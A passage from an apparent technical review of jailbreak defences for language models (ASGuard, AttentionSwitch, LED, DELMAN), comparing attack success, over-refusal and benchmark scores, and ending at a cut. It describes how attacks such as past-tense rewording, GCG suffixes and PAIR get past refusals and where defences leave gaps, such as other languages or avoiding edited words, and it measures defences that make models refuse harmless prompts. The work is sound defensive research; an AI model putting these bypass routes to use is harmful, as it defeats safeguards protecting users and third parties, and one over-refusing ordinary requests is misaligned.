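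## Scaling attention heads that jailbreaks exploit: ASGuard and AttentionSwitch, 2026

Scaling is a gentler alternative to pruning, which either keeps or removes each weight. It multiplies the output of a whole attention head by a factor that reduces the head's effect on later layers. Heads are a plausible place to intervene because *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that individual heads can significantly affect a chat model's safety. ASGuard learns a fixed scale for each head that a jailbreak exploits, which amounts to changing the model's weights. AttentionSwitch computes the scale from each prompt, which no fixed set of weights can reproduce.

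### How ASGuard finds vulnerable heads

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) aims to repair a known weakness in many chat models, which refuse a harmful request but answer it when somebody rewords it as a question about the past. Park and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, reworded each one 20 times and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. They then selected two groups of requests: those the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and those it refused in both tenses.

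To find out which parts of the model made the difference, they treated it as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward parts, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that its output can reach. They ran the model on both versions of a request and scored the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ by

$$(z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial(\text{input of }v)}\right|_{z'+\frac{k}{m}(z-z')}.$$

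Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the two runs, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's answer probabilities move. Like SNIP, this formula multiplies a gradient by the size of a change. But it averages the gradient over $m=100$ points between the two runs, so it depends less on the gradient at any single point.

Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, dropped the weaker ones among them, and compared the two groups. They called an attention head vulnerable if it appeared only in the group where the jailbreak had succeeded. Llama 3.1 8B had 11 vulnerable heads out of 1,024. The other three models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, had 7 to 10 each.

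Zeroing these heads lowered the attack success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for the same number of random heads, so the search does find heads that matter for this jailbreak. The evidence that these heads detect tense, as Park and colleagues suggest, is weaker. A simple classifier using the output of a single head was at most 77% accurate at telling past from present, where guessing gives 50%, and for some heads its accuracy was below 50%.

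### Folding a fixed scale into the weights

Zeroing a head also discards any useful information it carries. Park and colleagues therefore learned a scaling vector $s$ for each vulnerable head, with one factor for every number in the head's output. In Llama 3.1 8B a head outputs 128 numbers, so 11 heads need 1,408 factors. Training adjusts these factors to make refusals of the jailbreak prompts more likely, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

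The scaling looks like an extra step in the computation, but it can become part of the weights. Write $o$ for the head's output as a row of numbers and $W$ for the block of the output matrix that multiplies it. Then

$$(o\odot s)\,W = o\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\big) = o\,W',$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(s)$ is the matrix with the factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that

$$o=(2,1),\qquad s=(0.5,1),\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

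Scaling first gives $(1,1)$, which $W$ turns into $(5,3)$. The defender can instead permanently halve the first row of $W$, so that the unscaled output $(2,1)$ also gives $(5,3)$. The edited model has the same architecture as the original and takes no more computation to run.

Because $W'$ is the same for every input, a head scaled down to stop jailbreaks is also scaled down when somebody asks about history. This did little harm in some models but a lot in others. In Gemma 2 9B, scaling alone cut MMLU accuracy from 72.2% to 50.3%.

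The finished version of ASGuard therefore uses the scaling only during training. Park and colleagues learn an exaggerated scaling, hold it fixed while they fine-tune the model's weights on refusals, and then remove it. They call this preventative fine-tuning. Because the vulnerable heads are distorted during training, the model should have to build refusals on other parts, which still work once the heads return to normal. When they traced the jailbreak again in the retrained Llama model, ten of the eleven heads no longer appeared in the trace.

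### What ASGuard cost in refusals

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The over-refusal figures come from OR-Bench-Hard, a deliberately difficult set of harmless requests. The two fine-tuning rows show results for training on a mix of refusals and ordinary chat, without scaling.

| Method | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 42 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
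| Vulnerable heads zeroed | 29 | 34.7 | 65.2 |
| Vulnerable heads scaled | 13 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Full ASGuard | 8 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Random heads scaled | 25 | 43.3 | 67.4 |
| Full procedure on random heads | 5 | 89.0 | 68.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21 | 50.8 | 67.8 |
| Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3 | 80.3 | 67.7 |

ASGuard stopped most of the attacks and kept general knowledge intact, but it more than doubled over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Over-refusal also rose on three other models. On Qwen2.5 7B, attack success fell from 51% to 8% while over-refusal rose from 12.9% to 70.5%. On OLMo 2 7B, attack success fell from 28% to 9% and over-refusal rose from 43.5% to 69.2%. On Gemma 2, over-refusal rose from 70.5% to 88.0%, and 19% of attacks still succeeded.

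Park and colleagues nevertheless describe ASGuard as minimising over-refusal. It had the highest score on their combined measure for three of the four models, but on Gemma 2 both plain fine-tuning runs scored higher. Over-refusal makes up only one sixth of the combined score, the same share as MMLU, which hardly changed.

A fairer test is whether ASGuard gives more safety than ordinary fine-tuning for the same amount of over-refusal. On a straight line between the two fine-tuning runs, an attack success rate of 8% corresponds to an over-refusal rate of about 72%. ASGuard's over-refusal rate is 66.8%, about 5 points lower. But the attack test has only 100 requests, and three more successful attacks would have put ASGuard on the line. The comparison with random heads is more favourable to ASGuard, because applying the full procedure to random heads raised over-refusal to 89%.

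The repair also seems to have been less targeted than intended. Park and colleagues tested the Llama model they had trained against past-tense requests on two different attacks. The success rate fell from 15% to 1% for the suffix attack GCG, and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, which rewrites a request in logical notation. Models they had trained specifically against these attacks did hardly any better, at 1% and 13%. This helps defenders, but it is what we would expect if the training had mostly made the model more likely to refuse requests in general.

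The experiments used the same 100 requests to find the heads, train the model and measure past-tense attacks, so those success rates may be too low for new requests. Attack success can fall without a large rise in over-refusal. In the same experiments, RepBend, a fine-tuning method that pushes a model's internal activations away from unsafe states, cut attack success on Qwen from 51% to 30% while over-refusal stayed at about 12%.

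### AttentionSwitch: a new scale for each prompt

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, leave all the model's weights frozen and add a small controller to some of the heads. For each token of the prompt, a head produces a query, a list of numbers that determines which other tokens it draws on. The controller turns the query into one positive number and multiplies the head's whole output by it:

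$$\alpha = \exp\left[\log 5\cdot\tanh\left(\frac{\tilde q\cdot w}{\sqrt{d}}+b\right)\right].$$

Here $\tilde q$ is the query after normalisation, $d$ is its length, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. The scale lies between 0.2 and 5. If the term in round brackets is 0, the head's output is unchanged. A value of 1 multiplies the output by about 3.4, and a value of −1 multiplies it by about 0.29. AttentionSwitch can therefore amplify a head on one prompt and suppress it on another.

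This is why AttentionSwitch can't be folded into the weights. A fixed $s$ can be absorbed into a single matrix $W'$, but here every token would need its own matrix. The method thus falls just outside the class of defences that change weights, although scaling a fifth of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B adds only about 26,000 numbers. The scaling applies only while the model reads the prompt, and affects the answer through what the model has stored about the prompt.

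ASGuard chooses its heads first and learns their scales afterwards. Obidov and colleagues argue that the best heads to change depend on how one changes them, so they learn the selection and the scales together. Each head gets a trainable score. The first round of training keeps all heads active. In the second round, each step adds random noise to the scores and uses only the highest-scoring heads. Selecting the top heads has no gradient, so a smooth approximation is used to update the scores. The final round fixes the chosen heads and refines their scales.

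To test the two ideas separately, Obidov and colleagues trained versions with one or both removed. They measured the share of harmful prompts that each version rejected, averaged over five models. Without any defence, the average was 71.2%.

| | Scale computed from the prompt | Fixed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and scales learned together | 96.6 | 82.9 |
| Heads chosen first | 92.7 | 80.8 |

Learning the heads and scales together added 2 to 4 points, while computing the scale from the prompt added 12 to 14. A defender could fold roughly the fixed-scale version into the weights, though this would also scale the heads while the model writes its answer. So about half of the improvement seems to need a scale that varies with the prompt. Varying the scale raised the share of harmful prompts rejected only from 98.1% to 99.6% in Llama 3.1, but from 56.3% to 91.6% in OpenChat-3.5.

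### The measured trade between rejection and over-refusal

The main comparison uses 2,115 harmful prompts, 235 from each of nine attacks, one of which is the plain harmful request. To measure side effects, Obidov and colleagues used 500 ordinary instructions, 250 harmless prompts that look suspicious (for example, a question about how to shoot a goal in football) and MMLU. They trained each defence on either 30 or 120 examples, half of them harmful. An automatic judge, WildGuard, classified the answers, and a human annotator agreed with it on 525 of 540.

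The closest competing method is DDPO, from *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It also leaves the weights frozen. A small network reads the model's internal state partway through and inserts one extra embedding to steer the later layers. The table gives percentages after training on 30 examples.

| Model | Defence | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary instructions answered | Suspicious-looking prompts refused | MMLU |
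|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 87.47 | 99.40 | 7.60 | 53.13 |
| | AttentionSwitch | 99.57 | 98.00 | 13.20 | 53.63 |
| | ASGuard | 89.98 | 99.40 | 9.60 | 52.78 |
| | DDPO | 97.02 | 97.80 | 8.80 | 42.74 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 98.68 | 4.40 | 98.80 | 24.15 |
| OpenChat-3.5 7B | None | 43.22 | 99.40 | 4.00 | 63.53 |
| | AttentionSwitch | 91.58 | 98.20 | 4.40 | 64.03 |
| | ASGuard | 75.08 | 93.60 | 14.80 | 63.60 |
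| | DDPO | 90.17 | 93.60 | 3.20 | 63.68 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 84.54 | 0.40 | 100.00 | 24.15 |

With AttentionSwitch, Llama rejected 256 more of the harmful prompts than it did undefended. It also refused 14 more of the 250 suspicious-looking prompts and failed on 7 more of the 500 ordinary instructions. OpenChat improved far more with almost no such side effects, probably because it had much more room to improve.

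More training increased both rejections and over-refusal. With 120 examples, the average rejection rate over five models rose from 96.6% to 99.1%, and the share of suspicious-looking prompts refused rose from 10.1% to 13.0%, compared with 8.6% for the undefended models. This over-refusal test was easier than the one in ASGuard's paper, where ASGuard's rates were much higher. Undefended Llama 3.1 refused only 7.6% of these prompts, compared with 28.9% of those Park and colleagues used.

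AttentionSwitch still rejected 96.4% of the harmful prompts on average when its training examples included no jailbreaks, only 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones. It therefore seems to strengthen the model's response to harm in general rather than teach it to recognize particular attacks.

### How far to trust the comparison

Full fine-tuning appears to have badly damaged the models as well as making them more cautious. The fine-tuned OpenChat refused every suspicious-looking harmless prompt but only 85% of the harmful ones. On MMLU, three of the five models scored exactly 24.15% after fine-tuning on 30 examples. That is slightly worse than guessing, and the scores would match if all three models always chose the same option.

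The training recipe is a likely cause of the collapse. Obidov and colleagues trained on the 30 examples eight times. Park and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 once on 1,000 examples, mostly ordinary chat, with half the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step). Their fine-tuned model refused too many harmless requests, but its MMLU score barely changed. Obidov and colleagues tuned their settings on 30 harmful and 30 harmless validation examples. A model that answers only 0.4% of ordinary instructions should have failed that check, so they probably didn't tune this baseline carefully.

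ASGuard may have had a similar disadvantage. Obidov and colleagues trained its scaling vectors with a learning rate of 0.001 and fine-tuned with 0.000001, and they describe this as consistent with the original implementation. For Llama 3.1, however, Park and colleagues give 0.09 and 0.000009, which are 90 and 9 times as high, and they trained the vectors for seven passes over the data instead of three. If Obidov and colleagues used a common optimiser such as Adam, which moves each number by roughly the learning rate at every step, three passes over 30 examples would change a scale by at most about 0.09, which hardly turns a head down. That would fit the results for DeepSeek 7B and Vicuna 13B, where ASGuard improved rejection by less than a point.

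ASGuard was also used outside its intended purpose, since it finds heads by comparing successful and failed versions of one attack. The nine attacks did not include past-tense rewording.

Obidov and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, as researchers who propose a method usually do, and there is no sign of bad faith. But they knew their own method best, and DDPO, the only rival that came close without ruining the model, was also theirs. After 30 examples, DDPO rejected 96.0% of harmful prompts on average, against 96.6% for AttentionSwitch, though DDPO answered fewer ordinary instructions. The comparison is good evidence that AttentionSwitch improves on an undefended model, but weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned ASGuard or careful fine-tuning.

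### Why a fifth of the heads works best

ASGuard changed about 1% of Llama's heads. AttentionSwitch worked best with 20 to 30%, as these average rejection rates show:

| Heads scaled | 30 training examples | 120 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.6 | 85.8 |
| 10% | 93.2 | 98.2 |
| 20% | 96.6 | 99.1 |
| 30% | 96.4 | 99.3 |
| 50% | 95.4 | 98.7 |
| 100% | 92.3 | 96.7 |

One per cent of heads is probably too few because different jailbreaks work through different heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, measured how strongly each head pushes a model towards refusal. The most important heads pushed less on jailbreak prompts than on plain harmful requests, but which heads weakened depended on the attack. Scaling a few heads can therefore be enough against one attack, as in ASGuard, but leave gaps when the defence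 has to cover nine.

The decline when every head is scaled looks like overfitting. The controller has to learn five times as many numbers as when it scales 20% of the heads, from the same few examples, so it can fit quirks of those examples. Consistent with this, the gap between scaling 20% and 100% of the heads shrinks from 4.3 points with 30 examples to 2.3 with 120. The peak is shallow. With 30 examples, the 20% and 50% settings differ by about one point, while the standard error across models is about two.

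Scaling more heads with AttentionSwitch did not make the models less helpful on ordinary instructions, where performance stayed at about 97%. By contrast, *DETAM* (2025), which redirects the attention of selected heads while the model runs, reports that modifying more heads harmed the quality of the model's text, especially in Vicuna 13B. AttentionSwitch may avoid this because its training includes harmless prompts paired with the undefended model's own answers, which teach the controller not to intervene on such prompts.

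Huang and colleagues instead tried to spread safety across more heads, since it is concentrated in a few. They fine-tuned four models on refusals while switching off a random half of the heads at each step, so that refusing would not depend on a small group. Under four jailbreak attacks, the rate of harmful answers fell from between 38 and 100% to at most 4% in most cases and 21% in the worst. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, where ASGuard had done badly, stayed within about 2.5 points of the original. These figures compare the retrained models with the originals, so some of the gain may come from the extra safety training rather than from switching off heads.

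### Attacks optimised again on the defended models

The main comparison uses a fixed set of attack prompts, but Obidov and colleagues also re-ran two attacks against each defended model. GCG optimised its suffixes on the model with the controller in place. PAIR used a second language model to keep rewriting a prompt in response to the defended model's answers. For this test they trained on 15 plain harmful and 15 harmless prompts. For comparison, they also report how models trained this way handled the fixed prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks rejected.

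| Model | GCG, undefended | GCG, fixed prompts | GCG, re-run | PAIR, undefended | PAIR, fixed prompts | PAIR, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 71.5 | 98.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 58.3 | 92.8 | 71.5 | 37.9 | 84.7 | 72.3 |
| OpenChat-3.5 7B | 35.3 | 94.5 | 87.7 | 30.2 | 89.4 | 75.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 71.9 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 47.2 | 99.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 91.5 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 57.9 | 97.5 | 89.4 |

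On average, 5.3% of the fixed attacks and 14.8% of the re-run attacks got through AttentionSwitch, compared with 40.8% without a defence, so most of the protection remained when the attacks were re-run. The main exception is PAIR on Llama, where the defence appears near-perfect against the fixed prompts but gives an improvement of only 7 points against the re-run attack. On average, 20.5% of the re-run attacks got through DDPO and 34.3% got through ASGuard.

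This is a better test than most defences in this literature have faced, but the attacks were not especially strong. Undefended Llama 3.1 rejected nine out of ten GCG prompts. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, four other attacks drew harmful answers from the undefended Llama 3 8B in 74 to 100% of cases. Nobody has reported how AttentionSwitch performs against those four attacks.

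## Editing the layers where jailbreaks succeed: LED, 2024, and DELMAN, 2025

LED and DELMAN change the weights of a few chosen layers, whereas ASGuard and AttentionSwitch scale attention heads. LED retrains layers that seem important for refusing harmful requests. DELMAN recalculates two feed-forward matrices so that particular harmful words lead to a refusal. Both draw on model editing, which researchers developed to correct individual facts in a model without retraining all of it.

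LED and DELMAN stopped most jailbreaks on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The evidence that harmful behaviour is located in particular layers or words is much weaker, because edits elsewhere often worked nearly as well.

### How model editing works

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, start by treating the second matrix of a feed-forward part, $W$, as a store of key–value pairs. The key $k$ is the list of numbers that enters this matrix for one token, and the value is the output, $v = Wk$. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", the key at the end of the name identifies him, and the value carries stored facts such as his sport. To change a fact, an editor looks for a new matrix that gives a different value for that key.

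Every token passes through the same matrix, so the change also affects other keys. Let $K_0$ hold the keys of ordinary text, $K$ the keys to edit and $V$ the values wanted for them. The new matrix solves

$$\min_W\; \lVert WK_0 - W_0K_0\rVert^2 + \lVert WK - V\rVert^2.$$

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, call the first term preservation and the second memorisation. The problem has an exact solution, so it needs no training:

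$$W = W_0 + (V - W_0K)\,K^{\top}\left(C + KK^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad C = K_0K_0^{\top}.$$

The bracket $V - W_0K$ is the difference between the wanted and current outputs. The matrix $C$ measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction. The full set of keys from a model's training is unavailable, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of text and multiply it by a factor $\lambda$, typically 15,000. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that $\lambda$ sets how strongly the edit retains old associations relative to new ones.

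Suppose the keys have two numbers, $W_0$ leaves them unchanged, and ordinary text uses the first direction eight times as much as the second:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.125\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose an editor wants the key $(1,1)$ to give $(1,-1)$. The table compares the formula with the smallest change to $W_0$ that achieves this exactly, computed without taking ordinary text into account.

| Key | Original output | Smallest exact change | Least-squares edit |
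|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), to be edited | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −0.8) |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −0.2) |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.6) |

The least-squares edit gets 90% of the way to the target and disturbs the common key only a fifth as much, because it places most of the change in the direction that ordinary text rarely uses. The rare key therefore changes a lot. Doubling $\lambda$ would reduce the disturbance to the common key slightly, from 0.2 to 0.18, but the edited output would reach only −0.64.

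### LED: retraining early layers to refuse

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, take from model editing the idea of changing only chosen layers. They don't use the formula above, but adjust the weights by gradient training. Their method, LED, has three steps:

1. Find the safety layers. Remove a run of consecutive layers and give the model a harmful request that it normally refuses. If it now complies, count every layer in that run. Repeat this for other runs and requests, and choose the layers with the highest counts.
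2. Find the toxic layers. While the model answers a jailbreak, use its output step to turn the internal state after each layer into token scores. Divide the score of the token that the model finally produces by the highest score at that layer. Choose the layers where this ratio averages more than 0.5.
3. Train the safety layers and a few middle layers on harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the states after the toxic layers also decode to the refusal.

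In Llama 2 7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, LED trained layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15. In Mistral 7B, it trained layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15. The toxic layers were 29 to 31 in both models. The training data came from 200 plain harmful requests and included no jailbreaks.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Zhao and colleagues trained the LoRA adapters on the same data as LED.

| Attack | Mistral: undefended | Mistral: LoRA | Mistral: LED | Llama 2: undefended | Llama 2: LoRA | Llama 2: LED |
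|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 64.8 | 32.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 100 | 34.2 | 10.9 | 43.3 | 12.8 | 0 |
| PAIR | 85.0 | 34.6 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 58.8 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 0 |
| GPTFuzzer | 100 | 39.6 | 13.4 | 23.5 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| DeepInception | 100 | 71.0 | 13.1 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 0.9 |

LED did far better than LoRA on Mistral, although more training data narrowed the gap. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model marks out of 10, Mistral's score fell from 7.26 to 7.08 and Llama 2's from 6.55 to 6.48. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they reran the attacks against the edited models.

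Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) later found, in *DELMAN*, that LED reduced general performance much more than the original paper reported. They rebuilt LED from its description and trained it on different harmful requests. Llama 2's MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.80, and Vicuna 7B's fell from 6.77 to 3.70. They were testing a rival to their own method and weren't using the original code, so these losses may partly reflect their version of LED. But the results suggest that the small loss in the original paper depends on careful settings.

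### DELMAN: linking harmful words to a refusal

DELMAN applies the least-squares formula directly. Wang and colleagues started with the 200 harmful requests in HarmBench and proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4 picks out the most harmful word or phrase in each request.
2. GPT-4 writes five sentences containing that word, and the average of the word's keys in these sentences becomes $k$.
3. Gradient descent finds the value $v$ that, when it replaces the layer's output at that word, makes the model most likely to answer "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that."
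4. The formula changes the second feed-forward matrices of layers 7 and 8 so that each $k$ leads towards its $v$, with $C$ estimated from Wikipedia text.

These two matrices hold about 90 million weights, or 1.3% of Llama 2 7B.

A word such as "bomb" also appears in harmless questions. Step 3 therefore minimises

$$-\log P_v(\text{refusal}\mid\text{request}) + \mu\, D\big(P_v(\cdot\mid u)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid u)\big),$$

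where $u$ is the question "What is [the word]?", $P$ is the original model, $P_v$ is the model with $v$ inserted, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term penalises any change in the answer to the harmless question. Its weight $\mu$ is 0.0625.

The instructions for step 2 tell GPT-4 to avoid harmful content, so the keys come mostly from harmless uses of the word. The edit will therefore shift the layer's output in much the same way whether the word appears in a harmful request or a history question. Only the later layers can distinguish the two, by combining the shifted output with the rest of the prompt. This makes the safeguard hard to get right, and it trains $v$ on just one form of harmless question.

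Wang and colleagues tested DELMAN on HarmBench and on three sets of requests that they hadn't used for editing. These are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the four sets, with LED in their own version:

| Model | Attack | Undefended | LED | DELMAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 91.0 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| | AutoDAN | 75.8 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| | PAIR | 79.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | GCG | 43.0 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
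| | AutoDAN | 24.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| | PAIR | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0 |

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* that a defence should get credit only for what it adds to a model's own refusals. By that standard, the perfect score against PAIR on Llama 2 is an improvement of less than two points, while the improvements on Vicuna are very large.

DELMAN raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.77 to 6.84 and lowered Llama 2's from 6.89 to 6.31. Vicuna lost between 0.1 and 3.3 points on each of seven other tasks, and Llama 2 lost up to 1.6 points on five and gained on two. On one of these tasks, the school maths test GSM8K, Wang and colleagues report about 98% accuracy for both undefended models. Hasan and colleagues measured 19.7% for Llama 2 Chat, so the 98% probably isn't ordinary accuracy and is weak evidence of whether the edit harmed reasoning.

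The larger gap is in testing for over-refusal. None of the benchmarks consists of harmless requests that contain dangerous-sounding words, which are the requests a model would be most likely to refuse wrongly after an edit tied to such words.

### Is harmful behaviour located in particular layers?

Zhao and colleagues tested their choice of layers by editing other layers in Mistral 7B. The attack success rates below are averages over PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and DeepInception.

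| Layers edited | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 7.26 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25.5 | 7.13 |
| 26 | 86.8 | 7.04 |
| 2 to 9 | 8.6 | 6.64 |
| 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 | 11.5 | 7.08 |
| 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 | 24.4 | 6.78 |

Layer 26 was clearly a poor choice. But layer 13, which was not among the safety layers, worked almost as well as layer 4 and lowered the MT-Bench score less. DELMAN's success also suggests that the edited layers need not be safety layers. It edits layers 7 and 8 of Llama 2, neither of which LED changes, and Wang and colleagues took these layers from research on editing facts, without searching for layers involved in refusal.

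A simpler explanation is that an edit has to come early enough for later layers to act on it. Only five layers remain after layer 26, and by then much of the information about the request may already have reached the position where the answer begins. This would explain why editing many of the early and middle layers works, even if harmful behaviour isn't located in any of them.

LED's search for toxic layers can't settle the question, because the scoring method itself partly determines the result. The score compares each layer's output with the token the model finally produces. If the model always picks its highest-scoring token, the last layer must score exactly 1, and the layers just before it will tend to score highly too, since each layer only adds to the state it receives. The threshold is also so low that a layer can count as toxic even when it favours a refusal. For example, if a layer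 gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the model finally says "Sure", the layer scores 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, which is enough to count as toxic.

The search for safety layers is more convincing, since removing a few early layers made models answer requests they had refused. This shows that refusal depends on those layers, but not that jailbreaks exploit them. Zhao and colleagues also compared the internal states produced by jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. All three looked similar up to about layer 10. The harmless prompts then separated from the other two, which stayed similar through the middle layers and diverged only in the late ones. So the model may still represent a jailbreak as harmful well after the safety layers, which would make the middle layers a reasonable place to strengthen refusal.

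### Is it located in particular words?

DELMAN assumes that the choice of words matters, and its authors tested this directly. They edited the third-to-last word of each request in place of the harmful one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, a follow-up by largely the same team, also compared three language models as pickers of harmful words. The results are for Llama 2 7B under GCG:

| Words edited | Attack success | MT-Bench |
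|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 6.89 |
| Chosen by GPT-4 | 0.3 | 6.31 |
| Chosen by Qwen2.5 72B | 0.5 | 6.12 |
| Chosen by Llama 2 7B | 1.8 | 5.39 |
| Third-to-last word | 1.5 | 5.09 |

Almost any choice of words stopped the attack, but common words did more damage to ordinary conversation because they appear in harmless prompts far more often. This makes it unlikely that DELMAN works by correcting a few faulty associations between harmful words and harmful answers. It seems more likely that the edit makes refusal easier to trigger in general, and that rare, harmful words are simply good triggers.

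EVA extends DELMAN to models that take images. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, editing a randomly chosen piece of each image cut attack success from 51% to zero, but it also cut the model's score on a general image test from 56.9 to 10.4. Editing the piece that the harmful word attended to most also cut attack success to zero, but the score fell only to 55.5.

### New wordings, new attacks and other languages

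*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) explains that the key for a word depends on the word and the text before it. Text after the word can't change its key, so a GCG suffix leaves the edited word's key intact and has to overcome the edit through later tokens. An attacker who rewords the request can change the key or avoid the word.

The best evidence on this comes from EVA, in which Wang and colleagues re-ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against the edited models with the same settings as before. The text version of EVA is essentially DELMAN, and its results for Vicuna and Llama 2 against fixed prompts are the same as DELMAN's. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the three attacks and four sets of requests.

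| Model | Undefended | Edited, fixed prompts | Edited, attacks re-run | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 82.1 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 6.77 / 6.84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.89 / 6.31 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.93 / 7.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.79 / 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4 | 1.2 | 11.3 | 8.82 / 8.48 |

Most of the protection survived when the attacks could adjust to the new weights. The fixed prompts had understated attack success most on Qwen, where it rose almost tenfold. PAIR is the most relevant attack because it rewrites the whole prompt, and when re-run it succeeded only 11% of the time on both Vicuna and Mistral. This suggests that rewording alone does not easily get around the edit. But all three attacks are general-purpose, and none deliberately avoids the edited words.

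Editing Llama 2 on a single category of harm, such as chemical and biological weapons, also lowered attack success in others, such as misinformation. Wang and colleagues found that the keys of harmful words from different categories overlap heavily. This overlap could explain the transfer, but a general shift towards refusal would have the same effect.

Neither LED nor DELMAN was tested in other languages. A translated word reaches the model as different tokens, so its key in layers 7 and 8 may lie far from the key DELMAN edited. LED might transfer better because it trains on whole requests, but this is a guess.

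There is little independent evidence for either method. Xu and colleagues include neither among the 20 defences in their survey, and Mia and colleagues ran experiments only on defences that don't change the weights. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tests a similar method, DINM, which also fine-tunes a layer that it identifies as toxic, but uses it to make models write safer code. DINM raised the share of secure code from 67.7% to 79.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, and gave the largest average gain of the methods compared. This supports layer editing as a general technique, but not its use against an attacker who is trying to defeat it.

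### Whether repeated edits do damage

Wang and colleagues present DELMAN as a way to patch a model each time a new jailbreak appears. They tested two sequences of four edits on Llama 2, with each edit covering one category of harm. MT-Bench scores afterwards were 6.35 and 6.64, no worse than the 6.31 after a single large edit. GCG succeeded 3 to 4% of the time on average, compared with 0.3% after the single edit, and up to 10% of the time on one set of requests. Four edits are too few to show what would happen over months of patching, and Wang and colleagues say the question needs more study.

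A later edit can undo an earlier one, because the matrix $C$ in the formula protects the keys of ordinary text but doesn't include earlier edits unless somebody adds them. In the two-number example, the first edit moved the output for $(1,1)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(1,-0.8)$. Suppose a second edit, with the same $C$, is meant to restore the original output for the rare key $(0,1)$. It largely succeeds, but it also moves the output for $(1,1)$ back up to $(1,0.62)$, which undoes most of the first edit. DELMAN's edits conflict less because they all have the same refusal as their target.

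Research on editing facts shows how bad the damage can get. Before any edits, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, correctly answered 27.0% of questions about facts unrelated to the edits. After Meng and colleagues made 10,000 separate edits with an older method, ROME, it answered 0.9% correctly. When they instead made all 10,000 edits jointly with the least-squares formula, it answered 26.6%. But Gupta and colleagues could change at most 256 facts at once in a single layer of Llama 2 7B before performance declined, and spreading the edit over several layers didn't help that model. DELMAN's edit for 200 requests is close to that number, although refusals that share one target may take up less room than unrelated facts.

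A defender could avoid much of the build-up by keeping the original weights and redoing one joint edit on them whenever the list of harmful words grows. This would be practical, since editing Vicuna took about 0.4 hours on a single graphics card in the EVA experiments. The list would still have to stay short enough to fit in the edited layers.

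## Mixing adapters trained on clean and attacked text: AdpMixup, 2024

LED, DELMAN and the defences before them each change a single model. A defender can instead average the weights of two versions of a model, one accurate on ordinary text and the other trained on attacks. AdpMixup does this for text classifiers, using small adapters, and calculates new mixing proportions for each input. It beat adversarial training on attacked texts prepared in advance, but the paper doesn't report any attacks on the mixed model itself.

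### Averaging robust image classifiers

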